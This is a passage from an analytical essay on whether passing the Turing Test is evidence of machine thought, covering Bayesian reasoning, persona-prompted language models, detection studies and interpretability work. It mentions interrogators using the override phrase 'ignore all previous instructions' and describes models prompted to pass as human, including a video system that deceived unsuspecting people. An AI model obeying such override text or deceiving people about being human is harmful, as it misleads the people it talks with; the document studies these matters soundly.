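Logical behaviourists could take a high enough score, over a wide enough range of conversations, as a direct measure of thought, because they hold that the essential feature of thought is the behaviour that the test samples. But the score could not show that behaviourism is true, because critics of behaviourism can expect the same score.

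## If passing is not proof, is it evidence?

The lookup table and the Chinese Room are objections to the claim that passing conclusively proves thought. But people seldom have such proof of what they infer from behaviour. A doctor who hears a certain cough can reasonably suspect bronchitis, even though other illnesses cause the same cough. Likewise, a pass might make it probable that a machine thinks, even if some machines could pass without thinking.

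### Moor's inductive test

According to Saygin, Cicekli and Akman's survey, *Turing Test*, the philosopher James Moor argued in 1976 that the test is significant for computer thought "if it is interpreted inductively". In his view, a pass supports the hypothesis that the machine thinks, and later evidence can strengthen or overturn that hypothesis. Moor considered a pass sufficient to justify the hypothesis but not necessary, since there might be other evidence that a machine thinks.

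He gave two reasons for trusting the test. First, an interrogator can use conversation to examine, directly or indirectly, almost everything people count as a sign of thinking. She cannot watch the machine cook, for example, but she can ask it why a sauce has curdled and how to rescue it. Second, the test encourages severe questioning, so a machine with only one skill, however impressive, will not pass.

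Keith Gunderson objected that playing the imitation game is only one example of what a thinker can do. He imagined a salesman who advertises the Swish 600 vacuum cleaner as "all-purpose" and shows a customer that it picks up dust. When she asks whether it also picks up paper, straw or mud, he can only repeat that it picks up dust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that conversation draws on many abilities, such as memory, some arithmetic and an understanding of game rules, and that a machine with these abilities could use them for other tasks.

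This answer is more convincing for people than for machines. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) describe AI as combining superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns not found in people. Someone who can explain the rules of chess can usually play a legal game, but an interrogator cannot assume the same of a machine.

Moor also separated two objections that are easy to confuse. He accepted that learning how a machine works inside could change our minds about it, but he thought nobody had established that we need to know how it works before we can conclude anything. He was still defending the inductive interpretation in *The status and future of the Turing test* (2001). One example he gave that year is a machine that passes and then turns out to have been operated by a person by remote control. We would withdraw our conclusion,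 but that doesn't mean it was unreasonable when we drew it.

Proudfoot complains that Moor's interpretation neglects Turing's interest in what intelligence is, as distinct from how to find evidence of it. That criticism may be fair, but a pass could be good evidence of thought whatever Turing had in mind.

### Stalker's mechanical explanation

In a 1978 reply to Moor, Douglas Stalker took him to be arguing from explanation. On this reading, Moor believes that other people think because this helps to explain what they do, and he wants to explain a computer's success in the same way. Stalker objected that Moor had not shown this to be the best explanation, and proposed one that mentions only the computer's physical structure, its program and its surroundings. He argued that explanations that refer to thinking may suit people, but that computers differ from people in fundamental ways.

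In the same year, Moor answered that the two explanations can both be true. One can explain what a computer does by describing its physics, its circuits or its program, and none of these descriptions makes the others false. An explanation in terms of thought could be another such description, and a much easier one to follow than an account of "millions of changes in circuit states".

Moor must be right that a mechanical explanation does not exclude a mental one, as Sandy argued about cash registers in Hofstadter's dialogue. But their compatibility is no reason to believe both. We can say that a thermostat wants the room to be warm without contradicting physics, yet few people believe that it wants anything. Moor also needs a reason to think that the mental explanation is true of the machine, or at least that it helps explain the machine's behavior.

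In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred a single hidden quantity from a model's outputs, interpreted it as the strength of a belief, and tested whether an observer could use it to predict the model's replies to new prompts. They found that describing highly capable models as having beliefs is useful, and that more capable models were generally more predictable in this way.

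This supports Moor's suggestion that mental explanations can be practical, but it is weaker evidence that the models really believe anything. Suppose the programmers filled the lookup table with the replies Block's aunt would give. Anyone who knew her beliefs could predict the table's replies, but the beliefs would be hers. A model that learned from the writing of millions of people with beliefs might be predictable for a similar reason.

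### How much should a pass change someone's mind?

Bayes's rule, a theorem of probability, shows how strongly a piece of evidence supports a hypothesis. Let C be the hypothesis that a machine has some cognition. In the form that uses odds, the rule is:

odds of C after a pass = odds of C before it × P(pass | C) / P(pass | not C)

P(pass | C) is the probability that the machine would pass if it had cognition, and P(pass | not C) is the probability that it would pass if it had none. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second.

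Suppose 100 of 1,000 machines have cognition. Before the test, the odds that a randomly chosen machine has cognition are 1 to 9. Suppose 90 per cent of the machines with cognition would pass, but only 5 per cent of the others. The likelihood ratio is 90/5 = 18, so a pass changes the odds to 18 to 9, or 2 to 1. Counting the machines gives the same answer, since 90 with cognition pass and 45 without it do. A pass therefore raises the probability that a machine has cognition from 10 per cent to about 67 per cent.

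If engineers become much better at building mindless machines that pass, so that 60 per cent of them do, the likelihood ratio falls to 90/60 = 1.5. The odds after a pass are then 1.5 to 9, or 1 to 6. Among the machines that pass, 90 have cognition and 540 do not. A pass now raises the probability of cognition from 10 per cent to about 14 per cent, even though the conversations may be as good as before.

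These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they help show what the disputes in earlier sections are about. A pass would be conclusive only if P(pass | not C) were zero. Block's table shows that it is logically possible for a mindless machine to pass, but Shieber's argument about the table's size shows that such tables add almost nothing to that probability in our universe. The odds before the test also matter. Someone certain that no machine can think starts with odds of zero, and no number of passes will change them.

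The same example can show why a pass is weaker evidence that a machine thinks as humans do than that it thinks at all. Suppose that only 20 of the 100 machines with cognition use the human process, and that 90 per cent of those 20 pass. Then 18 of the 135 machines that pass in the first version of the example use the human process. The odds are 2 to 1 that a passing machine thinks, but 13 to 2 against its using the human process.

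The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises Moor for apparently treating the test as a single event that a machine either passes or fails. It argues that our confidence should depend on how long the games last, how skilled the interrogators are and how many games the machine plays. A mindless machine might pass once by luck, but it probably won't keep passing through many long games against experts.

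Whether repetition helps depends on why mindless machines pass. Suppose each mindless machine has a 5 per cent chance of passing any test, each machine with cognition has a 90 per cent chance, and the results of different tests are independent. Two passes then give a likelihood ratio of 18 × 18 = 324, which raises the odds that a machine has cognition from 1:9 to 36:1. But if the 5 per cent that pass are machines with a trick that works every time, they will pass the second test too, so a second pass adds almost no evidence. New interrogators with different questions are more useful because they might ask something that defeats the trick.

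### Machines designed to pass

More than a decade before language models passed the test, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong predicted in *The flawed Turing test* that the first machine to pass would not be intelligent or conscious. He compared the interrogator to a school inspector judging the all-round education of some 14-year-olds. The pupils discuss the French Revolution knowledgeably, answer questions about prime numbers and can all play pieces from a Mozart opera. Then the inspector learns that the head teacher had guessed the questions and that the school has taught nothing else for three years. The answers are still correct, but they are now only weak evidence about the rest of the pupils' education.

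Armstrong thought that if an AI built to track rats across a city unexpectedly passed the Turing Test, we could conclude that it was very likely conscious or intelligent. But he expected the first machines that passed to be designed for the test, since nearly everyone in the field has heard of it. A mindless machine is much more likely to pass if it was designed to, which lowers the likelihood ratio in Bayes's rule. Richard Purtill had a similar worry in 1971, when he called the game "just a battle of wits between the questioner and the programmer".

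In a discussion below his post, Armstrong also considered a machine that simulates a particular person's whole brain. If it passed, he would regard it as conscious, because its builders were trying to copy a brain and a badly flawed copy would probably fail. He would want more proof from a system whose builders had used masses of data to pass the test. Equally good conversations could therefore justify different conclusions about two machines. A pass by the brain simulation would also be some evidence that it used the human process, since its builders were trying to reproduce that process.

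Armstrong imagined a machine that could only chat, and whose plans would sound good but fail. Language models can do much more, including writing programs that work, and OpenAI did not build GPT-4.5 just to win the imitation game. But it did train the model on human text, which is full of the signs that an interrogator looks for, and Jones and Bergen then told the model what kind of person to play. A pass by GPT-4.5 is therefore weaker evidence than a pass by Armstrong's rat tracker would be, but stronger than one by a machine that could only chat.

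Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober make a related argument about consciousness, meaning whether a system has any experience at all. They argue that if we met aliens whose behaviour was as sophisticated as ours, we should assume they were conscious, because otherwise humans would have been implausibly lucky to be conscious when similar beings were not. They do not extend this assumption to machines designed to show the outward signs of human consciousness. These machines are mimics, and their designers' wish to reproduce the signs can explain why the machines show them.

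Biologists call the viceroy butterfly a mimic because it looks very like the monarch. Birds avoid monarchs, which taste bad, so a viceroy benefits from the resemblance however it tastes. Its colours are therefore poor evidence of its taste. Biologists long thought that viceroys were good to eat, but when they offered birds viceroys without their wings, the birds often disliked the taste. A mimic may have the property that its appearance suggests, but one has to find this out in some other way. Similarly, Schwitzgebel and Pober's argument does not rule out conscious machines.

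The argument is weaker when applied to thought because, as Block noted, intelligence is harder to fake than pain. A machine can imitate small talk about the weekend by copying the way people talk. To imitate a person solving an unfamiliar logic puzzle, however, it has to produce a correct solution, which it cannot do just by copying their style. How much mimicry weakens a pass as evidence of thought therefore depends on the conversation.

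### Could only something with human experience pass?

In 1990, Robert French argued that the test is far harder for a machine than Turing supposed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that nothing could pass without a "human subcognitive substrate", the unconscious associations that people acquire by living human lives. French concluded that the test is "virtually useless" because an intelligent machine without those associations would fail. But if he was right, a pass would be excellent evidence that a machine resembled people even below the level of conscious thought.

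French's examples are judgments people can make without being able to say how. He thought English speakers would agree that the made-up name "Flugblogs" is bad for a breakfast cereal and "Flugly" is good for a teddy bear. They would also rate pens higher as weapons than grand pianos as wheelbarrows. These ratings depend on countless associations with sounds and objects, and French did not think programmers could list them all. Donald Michie made a similar point about the invented words "platch", "snorp" and "brell". English speakers know at once how to pronounce their plurals, although most could not state the rule.

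French also suggested using associative priming. People recognise "butter" as a word slightly faster if they have just seen "bread", so an interrogator who knew the usual times could look for the same effect in each witness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that this would work in a test that uses typed messages and separate rooms partly to hide such clues. It also doubts that people agree about the names as much as French expected. One of its authors thinks "Flugly" would be a terrible name for a teddy bear because it sounds like "fugly", a rude word from the author's student days.

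The encyclopedia's more important reply is that a machine able to learn might acquire the associations as children do. Language models have made this reply much stronger. Nobody has to list the associations for them, because people's writing is full of clues about which sounds seem sweet or ugly and which objects can hurt someone. A model trained to predict that writing might learn to rate names for teddy bears even though it has never held one.

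Training on human text therefore weakens the inference from good ratings to human experience, since a machine can learn the results of that experience from what people have written. It is less of a problem for the inference from good ratings to thought. To predict so many human judgements, a model may have had to develop an inner organisation something like the one that produces them in people. Or it may have found another way, and we cannot tell which from the ratings alone.

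### From performance to human-level intelligence

In early February 2026, *Nature* published a comment in which Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen (not the Bergen who worked with Jones) and David Danks argued that language models already have human-level general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their argument that we infer that other people understand from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines the same way. Like Moor, they treat the evidence as cumulative: "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates."

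Chen and colleagues sorted the evidence into three levels, according to Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation, which is enough to pass the Turing Test. The expert level includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make. Chen and colleagues judged that the best models had reached the expert level, and that this was already more than we ask of most people. They did not claim that the models think the way humans do, because they said intelligence does not have to work as it does in humans.

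Success in many fields is a good answer to Gunderson's customer, who wanted to see what else the machine could do. It also makes it less likely that a model relies on a narrow trick. But successes in many fields are not independent evidence if they all have the same explanation. A sceptic who thinks models succeed by reproducing patterns in human writing will expect them to succeed wherever people have written enough.

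In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, the pharmacologist Vannacci (2026) makes much the same objection as Stalker. People built language models and know that they work by predicting the next token using statistics. Vannacci argues that this principle is enough to explain what the models do, so we need not suppose that they understand anything. To establish that a machine had general intelligence, one would have to show that its known mechanism could not fully explain its behaviour.

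This standard is too strict. If the brain produces human thought, then its mechanism fully accounts for our behaviour, and learning the details would not make us unintelligent. We can also know what a model learned to do without knowing how it does it. "Predict the next token" describes a task, and predicting the last line of a proof may require quite different steps from predicting the end of a proverb. Leon Bergen admits that researchers "lack a detailed account" of how the models' abilities emerged. But Vannacci is right that we know how models came to produce human-like text, and that this should affect how surprised we are when they do.

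In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that companies train models for the tests they will face, and that similar behaviour can come from quite different processes. They cite an experiment in which people and language models judged how reliable news sources were. The models often reached the same verdicts as the people but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often became less confident or withheld judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently.

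The experiment is good evidence that the models did not judge news sources as people do. That difference alone does not show that they lacked intelligence, as Block's Martians illustrate. Overconfidence is a real weakness, but it shows in behaviour, so a better behavioural test could detect it. In early 2026, Quattrociocchi and colleagues also played down the models' solutions to open mathematical problems as quick recombinations of known techniques. AI systems have since solved much harder problems, which weakens this part of their case.

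### How do we know that other people think?

Chen and colleagues' comparison with people recalls Turing's polite convention. *Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) makes a similar argument about consciousness. It considers a machine that no amount of interaction could distinguish from a person. Nobody has direct access to other people's consciousness, and the paper holds that our everyday confidence in it rests on their behaviour and our interactions with them. If that evidence is enough for people, consistency requires us to accept it for the machine too, rather than suspend judgement.

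Tim Maudlin, in a comment on the Daily Nous article, argues that we have more than behaviour to go on. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a plant. But if she learned that many people were making convincing imitations and that the shop might stock them, a glance would no longer be enough. We also know that other people have human brains and that engineers built the machine, and Maudlin thinks it would be irrational to ignore this. He says he is not prejudiced against unfamiliar materials, since he would find the inference from behaviour to thought more plausible for a silicon-based alien, which would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did.

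In Bayesian terms, our prior probability that a stranger can think is close to 1, even if she is asleep or speaks a language we don't know. A conversation with her can therefore add little to our confidence, whereas a conversation with a machine may have to provide nearly all the evidence that it thinks. People can treat the same conversation as equally strong evidence in both cases and still reasonably end up with different levels of confidence about the stranger and the machine.

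Still, Maudlin's reply does not explain how we became so confident that other people think. Each of us knows directly of only one brain that comes with thoughts. People credited one another with thought long before they knew what the brain was for; Aristotle, for example, believed that it cooled the blood. They must have relied largely on behaviour, along with the obvious similarity of other people's bodies and lives to their own.

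Searle makes this combination the basis of his alternative to the Turing Test. In the collection edited by Epstein and colleagues, he writes that the best way to know whether a system has a certain mental process is to be that system, but each of us can be only one. He is still completely confident that his dog has mental states, though much less sure about termites and fleas. His confidence rests partly on the dog's behaviour, but he can also see that it has eyes, ears and skin, and that what happens to it causes its behaviour through mechanisms relevantly like his own. His principle is that similar causal structures produce similar effects, not that the same behaviour means the same mental states.

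Searle then imagines how science might settle such cases. Suppose neurobiologists discovered a process, which he calls "ABC", that causes consciousness in humans and higher animals. Suppose they also found it in mice and pigeons but not in fleas or grasshoppers, and could explain the insects' behaviour by much simpler mechanisms, like those that turn plants towards light. Searle thinks we would regard this as conclusive proof that mice and pigeons are conscious as we are and that fleas and grasshoppers are not.

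Searle's method works better for pigeons than for machines. Finding ABC in a pigeon would be strong evidence of consciousness because ABC is the process that causes consciousness in us. Its absence from a machine would be much weaker evidence against consciousness, since Searle allows that something made of other materials might also have the power to cause it. His case against consciousness in fleas rests largely on a simple explanation of their behaviour, and no such explanation is available for a machine that can discuss a sonnet. The method can therefore identify minds produced much as ours are, but it gives little guidance about minds that work in some other way.

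### From words to bodies to brains

Harnad responds to the limits of conversation with a scale of harder tests. He calls the ordinary Turing Test T2. T3 is the Total Turing Test, which only a robot could pass. To pass T4, the machine would also have to match people internally, down to the workings of the nervous system.

Harnad adds a body because of what he calls the symbol grounding problem. Someone who tried to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone would find each unfamiliar symbol explained by more unfamiliar symbols. To learn what any of them meant, she would need to connect some of them with things in the world. A robot that passed T3 could both write about a hamburger and pick one out. T3 would rule out systems that pass T2 only by manipulating words, so passing it would be stronger evidence of thought. But as Searle's answer to the robot reply shows, it would not convince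 everyone that the robot understood the words.

Passing T4 would come close to meeting Searle's demand for a similar causal mechanism. It would also be far better evidence that a machine used the human process, because the test would compare the processes themselves. But T4 would exclude any thinker built differently from humans, including the Martians. Harnad prefers T3 because it is roughly the standard people use to judge that others have minds, which they do without examining anyone's neurons. He accepts that even a machine that passed T4 might have no mind, since the problem of other minds would remain.

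## Machines now pass: what do the results measure?

No robot is known to pass Harnad's T3, but language models have passed the ordinary Turing Test in one careful series of experiments. In another experiment, a language model failed almost every time. The outcome seems to depend on the model's instructions and the interrogators as well as the model, which makes it harder to say what a score measures.

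### Who passed, and with what instructions?

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as an interrogator and four as the human witness. They played 1,023 games in all, and a typical conversation had only eight messages.

Every language model received the rules, some recent news and the goal of convincing the interrogator that it was human. Some also received a persona. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the full prompt, which describes a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games. The prompt instructs the model to write fewer than five words most of the time, use a little slang, never end a sentence with a full stop, and not pretend to have "expansive world knowledge".

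The table gives the percentage of games in which interrogators chose the machine as the human:

| Machine | Undergraduates | Online participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

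The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

Jones and Bergen's standard for a pass, a score not significantly below 50 per cent, is easier to meet in a small sample. Online participants chose GPT-4.5 without a persona as the human in 32 of 76 games, or 42 per cent. This meets the standard because 76 games are too few to rule out guessing. The same rate over 760 games would clearly have failed. The undergraduates reliably spotted the models without personas, so Jones and Bergen conclude that these models did not robustly pass. The weakness in the standard does not affect the result for GPT-4.5 with the persona, which scored significantly above 50 per cent in both groups.

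Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73 per cent of games, which is a strange result for a test of whether people can tell two things apart. If the conversations had been indistinguishable, they would have chosen the machine about half the time. Reversing every verdict would have made them right in 73 per cent of games, so they were responding to some real difference between the model and the human witnesses and drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, which a machine may fit better than many people do. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

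To check whether five minutes was too short, Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games with 205 online participants, who had to talk for the full fifteen minutes. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Interrogators judged GPT-5 to be the human in 59 per cent of its games, LLaMa-3.1 in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent. People exchanged nearly three times as many messages as in the five-minute games, but this did not help them identify the language models. Both models had the persona, so the experiment does not show how they would have done without it in a longer game.

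### What did the interrogators ask?

Moor trusted the test partly because he expected severe questioning, but most of these interrogators made small talk. They asked about daily activities or personal details in 61 per cent of games, and about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50 per cent. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent.

Questions about human experiences, such as love or the feeling of wind on one's face, were among the least effective, probably because the models had learned from a lot of writing about them. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few people tried either, and Jones and Bergen point out that those who did may have been better interrogators anyway.

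When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned style, such as a typing error, or the flow of the conversation. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they did not think an AI would be so rude. Interrogators were more often right when they judged a witness to be human because it did not know something. Turing imagined the opposite test, in which a machine would have to show that it understood a sonnet it had written. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test now measures humanlikeness more directly than intelligence.

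### An experiment in which the machine failed

In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2026), Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, including Diane Proudfoot, tried to follow Turing's 1950 instructions more closely. Turing's benchmark was how often interrogators guess wrong when a man pretends to be a woman, so the team ran both that game and the machine version 37 times each, with no time limit.

The participants came from the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, and each took part in only one game. The interrogator sat in a separate room with two laptops, one for each witness, and practised using them before the game. The interrogator gave a verdict by sticking a note marked "COMPUTER" on one laptop and one marked "HUMAN" on the other.

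Interrogators correctly told a man from a woman in 16 of 37 games, or 43 per cent. They correctly told GPT-4-Turbo from a human in 36 of 37, or 97 per cent.

Temtsin and colleagues conclude that claims of a pass are premature, and suggest that their result may extend to other language models. The conclusion is too strong, because GPT-4-Turbo's failure doesn't invalidate GPT-4.5's success. Their experiment also tested only one older model with one prompt, which gives little reason to expect other models to fail.

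### Why did the two experiments disagree?

The choice of benchmark cannot explain the disagreement. Interrogators who are right 97 per cent of the time have caught the machine whether the benchmark is 50 per cent or 43. When GPT-4.5 used its persona, Jones and Bergen's interrogators were right only 27 per cent of the time, so it would have passed by either benchmark.

Temtsin and colleagues suspect that short games helped the machines. Their own interrogators took about 14 minutes on average to identify the computer. But Jones and Bergen's models also passed in fifteen-minute games, and Temtsin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in nine out of ten games lasting seven minutes. They found no significant effect of duration on accuracy in their own data, but this is weak evidence against an effect because their interrogators misidentified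 the computer only once.

The prompts differed a great deal. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to play a student, but also to answer "in formal language for up to two sentences" while making frequent grammatical errors, which is an odd way for a student to chat. They also told it to wait before answering, which a model cannot do just by producing text, and they don't describe using software to add a delay. If the replies came at once, judges may have recognized the machine by its speed alone.

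An earlier experiment by Jones and colleagues suggests that the prompt can matter a lot. In a two-party test, people judged GPT-4o with a persona to be human 77 per cent of the time. In the three-party test, without a persona, it scored 21 per cent. The harder format must explain part of that drop, but the same model can evidently do very well or very badly.

The interrogators probably differed too. People in the New Zealand experiment were better at spotting GPT-4-Turbo than Jones and Bergen's participants were at spotting ELIZA. Someone who has practised and plays a single game in a quiet room may pay more attention than someone playing eight rounds at home for money. Of Jones and Bergen's two groups, the undergraduates were more accurate, perhaps because they could ask a fellow student about campus lunch spots. To measure how much each difference contributed, researchers would have to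 change one at a time, for instance by testing GPT-4-Turbo with the successful persona in the New Zealand laboratory.

### Is there nothing to notice, or do people miss it?

An interrogator may fail to identify a machine because its text contains nothing that distinguishes it from human writing, in which case nobody could do better than guess. Or the text may contain a trace of its source that the interrogator overlooks or misreads. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment designed to separate these possibilities.

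The experimenters used eight short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding, each followed by a question about what a character meant or did. They collected answers from people and GPT models and kept only the correct ones. They then showed each interrogator a story with one human and one machine answer, and asked either which answer was the human's or which was the AI's. More than 3,800 people made one judgement each. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also acted as interrogators.

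This was not a Turing Test in the usual sense. Nobody held a conversation or could ask a follow-up question, and the models were not told to imitate people.

Zhao and colleagues measured performance with a quantity called sensitivity, written d′, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a habit of giving one answer:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50 per cent, about 1 for 84 per cent and about −1 for 16 per cent. So an interrogator with 84 per cent hits and 16 per cent false alarms has a d′ of about 2, while one who guesses has a d′ of 0.

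An experiment at Université Paris Cité shows why the false alarms matter. According to Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026), seven language models acted as interrogators and could put up to ten questions to a hidden person or machine. They called people human in 123 of 140 tests (88 per cent) and called machines human in 46 of the 49 tests in which the machine had only minimal instructions (94 per cent). If the first figure is the hit rate and the second the false-alarm rate, then d′ = 1.17 − 1.55 = −0.38. The models usually answered "human" and were bad at telling people from these machines.

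In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, a hit meant saying "first" when the answer the interrogator was looking for came first, and a false alarm meant saying "first" when it came second. They calculated d′ for each pair of answers and averaged the results:

| Machine answers from | Interrogators | d′ when looking for the AI | d′ when looking for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | People | 1.36 | 1.10 |
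| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| GPT-5 | People | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

People found GPT-5's answers much harder to identify than GPT-4's, but GPT-5 itself identified them easily. A simple statistical classifier using 12 features, such as length, punctuation and typing errors, separated human answers from GPT-4's with 98 per cent accuracy and from GPT-5's with 92.5 per cent. GPT-5's answers therefore still differed detectably from human ones, though most people missed the difference.

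Zhao and colleagues partly explain why. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, so length was a good clue. GPT-5's answers weren't longer than people's, but had denser punctuation and fewer typing errors, and many people still relied on length. When GPT-4 was the interrogator, it tended to pick the longer answer as the human one, which gave it a score well below zero. Like the interrogators who preferred GPT-4.5 to real people, it responded to a real difference between the human and the machine but mistook one for the other.

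People also did better when looking for the AI's answer than when looking for the human's. The two tasks are logically the same, since identifying one answer identifies the other. Jones and Bergen asked their interrogators to choose the human, which may have made the task harder.

A persona prompt might remove the traces in these answers. Jones and Bergen's prompt, for example, forbade full stops at the end of sentences, and so removed some of the punctuation that revealed GPT-5. Hager and colleagues tested this by giving 557 pairs of Jones and Bergen's transcripts to new judges. The original interrogators had judged 55 per cent of these pairs correctly. GPTZero, a commercial program that looks for statistical patterns typical of language models, judged 89 per cent correctly when it received only the witnesses' messages. Two newer language models also did better than the interrogators, with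 Claude Opus 4.6 judging 78 per cent correctly and GPT-5.5 judging 76 per cent correctly.

The persona misled the language models much as it had misled people. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 96 per cent without a persona to 59 per cent with one, and GPT-5.5's fell from 93 to 58. GPTZero's accuracy stayed about the same, so the persona hid the signs of machine writing from readers without removing them. The language models had an advantage as judges because they were newer than the models they judged and may have seen similar text in training.

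A trace of this kind shows that a language model wrote the text, but not that it was written without thought. GPTZero was right about ELIZA only 59 per cent of the time, while the two language models identified it every time. People who write in a second language may leave traces too, and nobody takes these as a sign that they are not thinking.

### Would the machines fool an expert?

In Searle's Weak reading, the judge is an expert, but none of these experiments tested the machines with expert human interrogators. Jones and Bergen used laypeople. Temtsin and colleagues excluded people from computer science and philosophy because Turing had said in 1952 that the interrogator should not be an expert on machines. A machine that passes the test Turing described could therefore still fail Searle's.

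It isn't clear how much better an expert would do. Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between accuracy and how much interrogators said they knew about language models or how often they used chatbots. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, frequent users were better at identifying GPT-5's answers when they were looking for the AI rather than the human. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) suggests letting participants use the internet and work with other AIs. An interrogator who could run GPTZero during the game might have caught most of the machines that fooled Jones and Bergen's participants.

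However, a machine can imitate intelligent behaviour well even if an expert can spot it by its punctuation. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the classifier could separate the answers even though all of them were correct. The Weak reading is about imitating intelligence, which is different from imitating a human. Jones and Bergen's results are good evidence that a machine can chat like a young person well enough to fool laypeople for fifteen minutes. They are less informative about intelligent behaviour, because interrogators seldom tested it and the persona prompt instructed the models to hide some of it.

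Someone who does not suspect a machine at all is at the opposite extreme from an expert. In October 2026 the company Tavus announced that its system Griffin had passed a video Turing Test. Infobae's *Una IA convenció a la mitad de quienes hablaron con ella* (2026) reports that 26 of 54 people took Griffin for a human in a one-minute call, compared with one of 41 for the company's earlier system. But Tavus had told them they would be talking to another participant, and asked about their suspicions only afterwards. Since nobody was trying to identify a machine, the result is better evidence of how easily such a system could deceive people than of whether it could pass a Turing Test.

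No one seems to have published a three-party text test of the flagship language models released in late 2026. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) compared 37 AI systems with people on six tasks, including conversation, captioning pictures and estimating colours, and used 1,916 human judges. But a more capable model will not necessarily score higher in a Turing Test. GPT-4.5 was far more capable than ELIZA, yet without a persona it barely did better.

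### The same model with a different score

A language model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and they do not change during a conversation. To choose each token, the model uses those weights to process all the text it has received so far:

probabilities for the next token = f(weights, prompt, conversation)

The prompt is part of the model's input, so changing it can change every reply while the weights stay the same. If an interrogator asks about the causes of the First World War, a model with no persona may give a tidy summary. If the prompt describes a teenager who knows little about the world, the model is more likely to reply "idk we did that in like 9th grade".

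This makes it difficult to treat the score as a measure of thought. A defender of the Modified Strong reading might say that GPT-4.5 thinks because it passed with the persona, and that it was also thinking when it failed without one, since a thinker may fail the test. That is consistent, but it means that thought does not explain the difference between 36 and 73 per cent. She could say instead that whether the model thinks on a particular occasion depends on the prompt. The prompt does change the computation, but it is hard to believe that instructions about slang and full stops turn a mindless process into a thinking one.

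Behaviourists have a different problem, because they count dispositions as well as actual behaviour. One of GPT-4.5's dispositions is to chat like a teenager when given a certain prompt, and it has that disposition even when nobody supplies the prompt. A single score therefore cannot settle whether the model thinks. Behaviourists could instead say the thinker is the model together with its prompt, but then the same weights could belong to many thinkers, one for each prompt that produces the right behaviour.

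The models also relied on a human-written prompt, which Jones and Bergen chose after trying five prompts and seven models. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". He and Jones argue that this doesn't undermine the pass, because every program needs instructions and developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. They are right on the Weak reading, since an imitation can succeed whoever planned it. The prompt also contains no ready-made replies, so using it is nothing like hiding a man in the machine. But anyone who infers thought from the performance has to allow for what came from the experimenters' knowledge of how people talk.

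The persona is another reason to doubt that the model produces its answers the way a human does. Turing expected a machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, and the prompt similarly instructs the model not to show much knowledge. A student may type "idk" because she never learned the answer, while a model with the persona may type it because the prompt describes someone who wouldn't know, even if it would have answered correctly without the persona.

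## What does looking inside a machine add?

An interrogator who reads "idk" cannot tell whether the machine doesn't know the answer or is playing a persona. Researchers with access to a language model's internals can record the numbers it computes while it answers a question, change some of them, and see what happens to the answer. So they don't have to rely on behaviour alone to find out whether the model uses the same process as people.

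### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that their company, Anthropic, released in October 2024. A model's neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate part of the model using 30 million artificial units called features. Only a few features are active at once, and many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a number ending in 9. For each question, they drew a graph of which features activated which others on the way to the answer.

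When the model added 36 and 59, the graph contained two main paths. On one, features for the rough size of the two numbers activated a feature for sums near 92. On the other, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths produced 95. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate off by less than 5 is enough to pick the right one.

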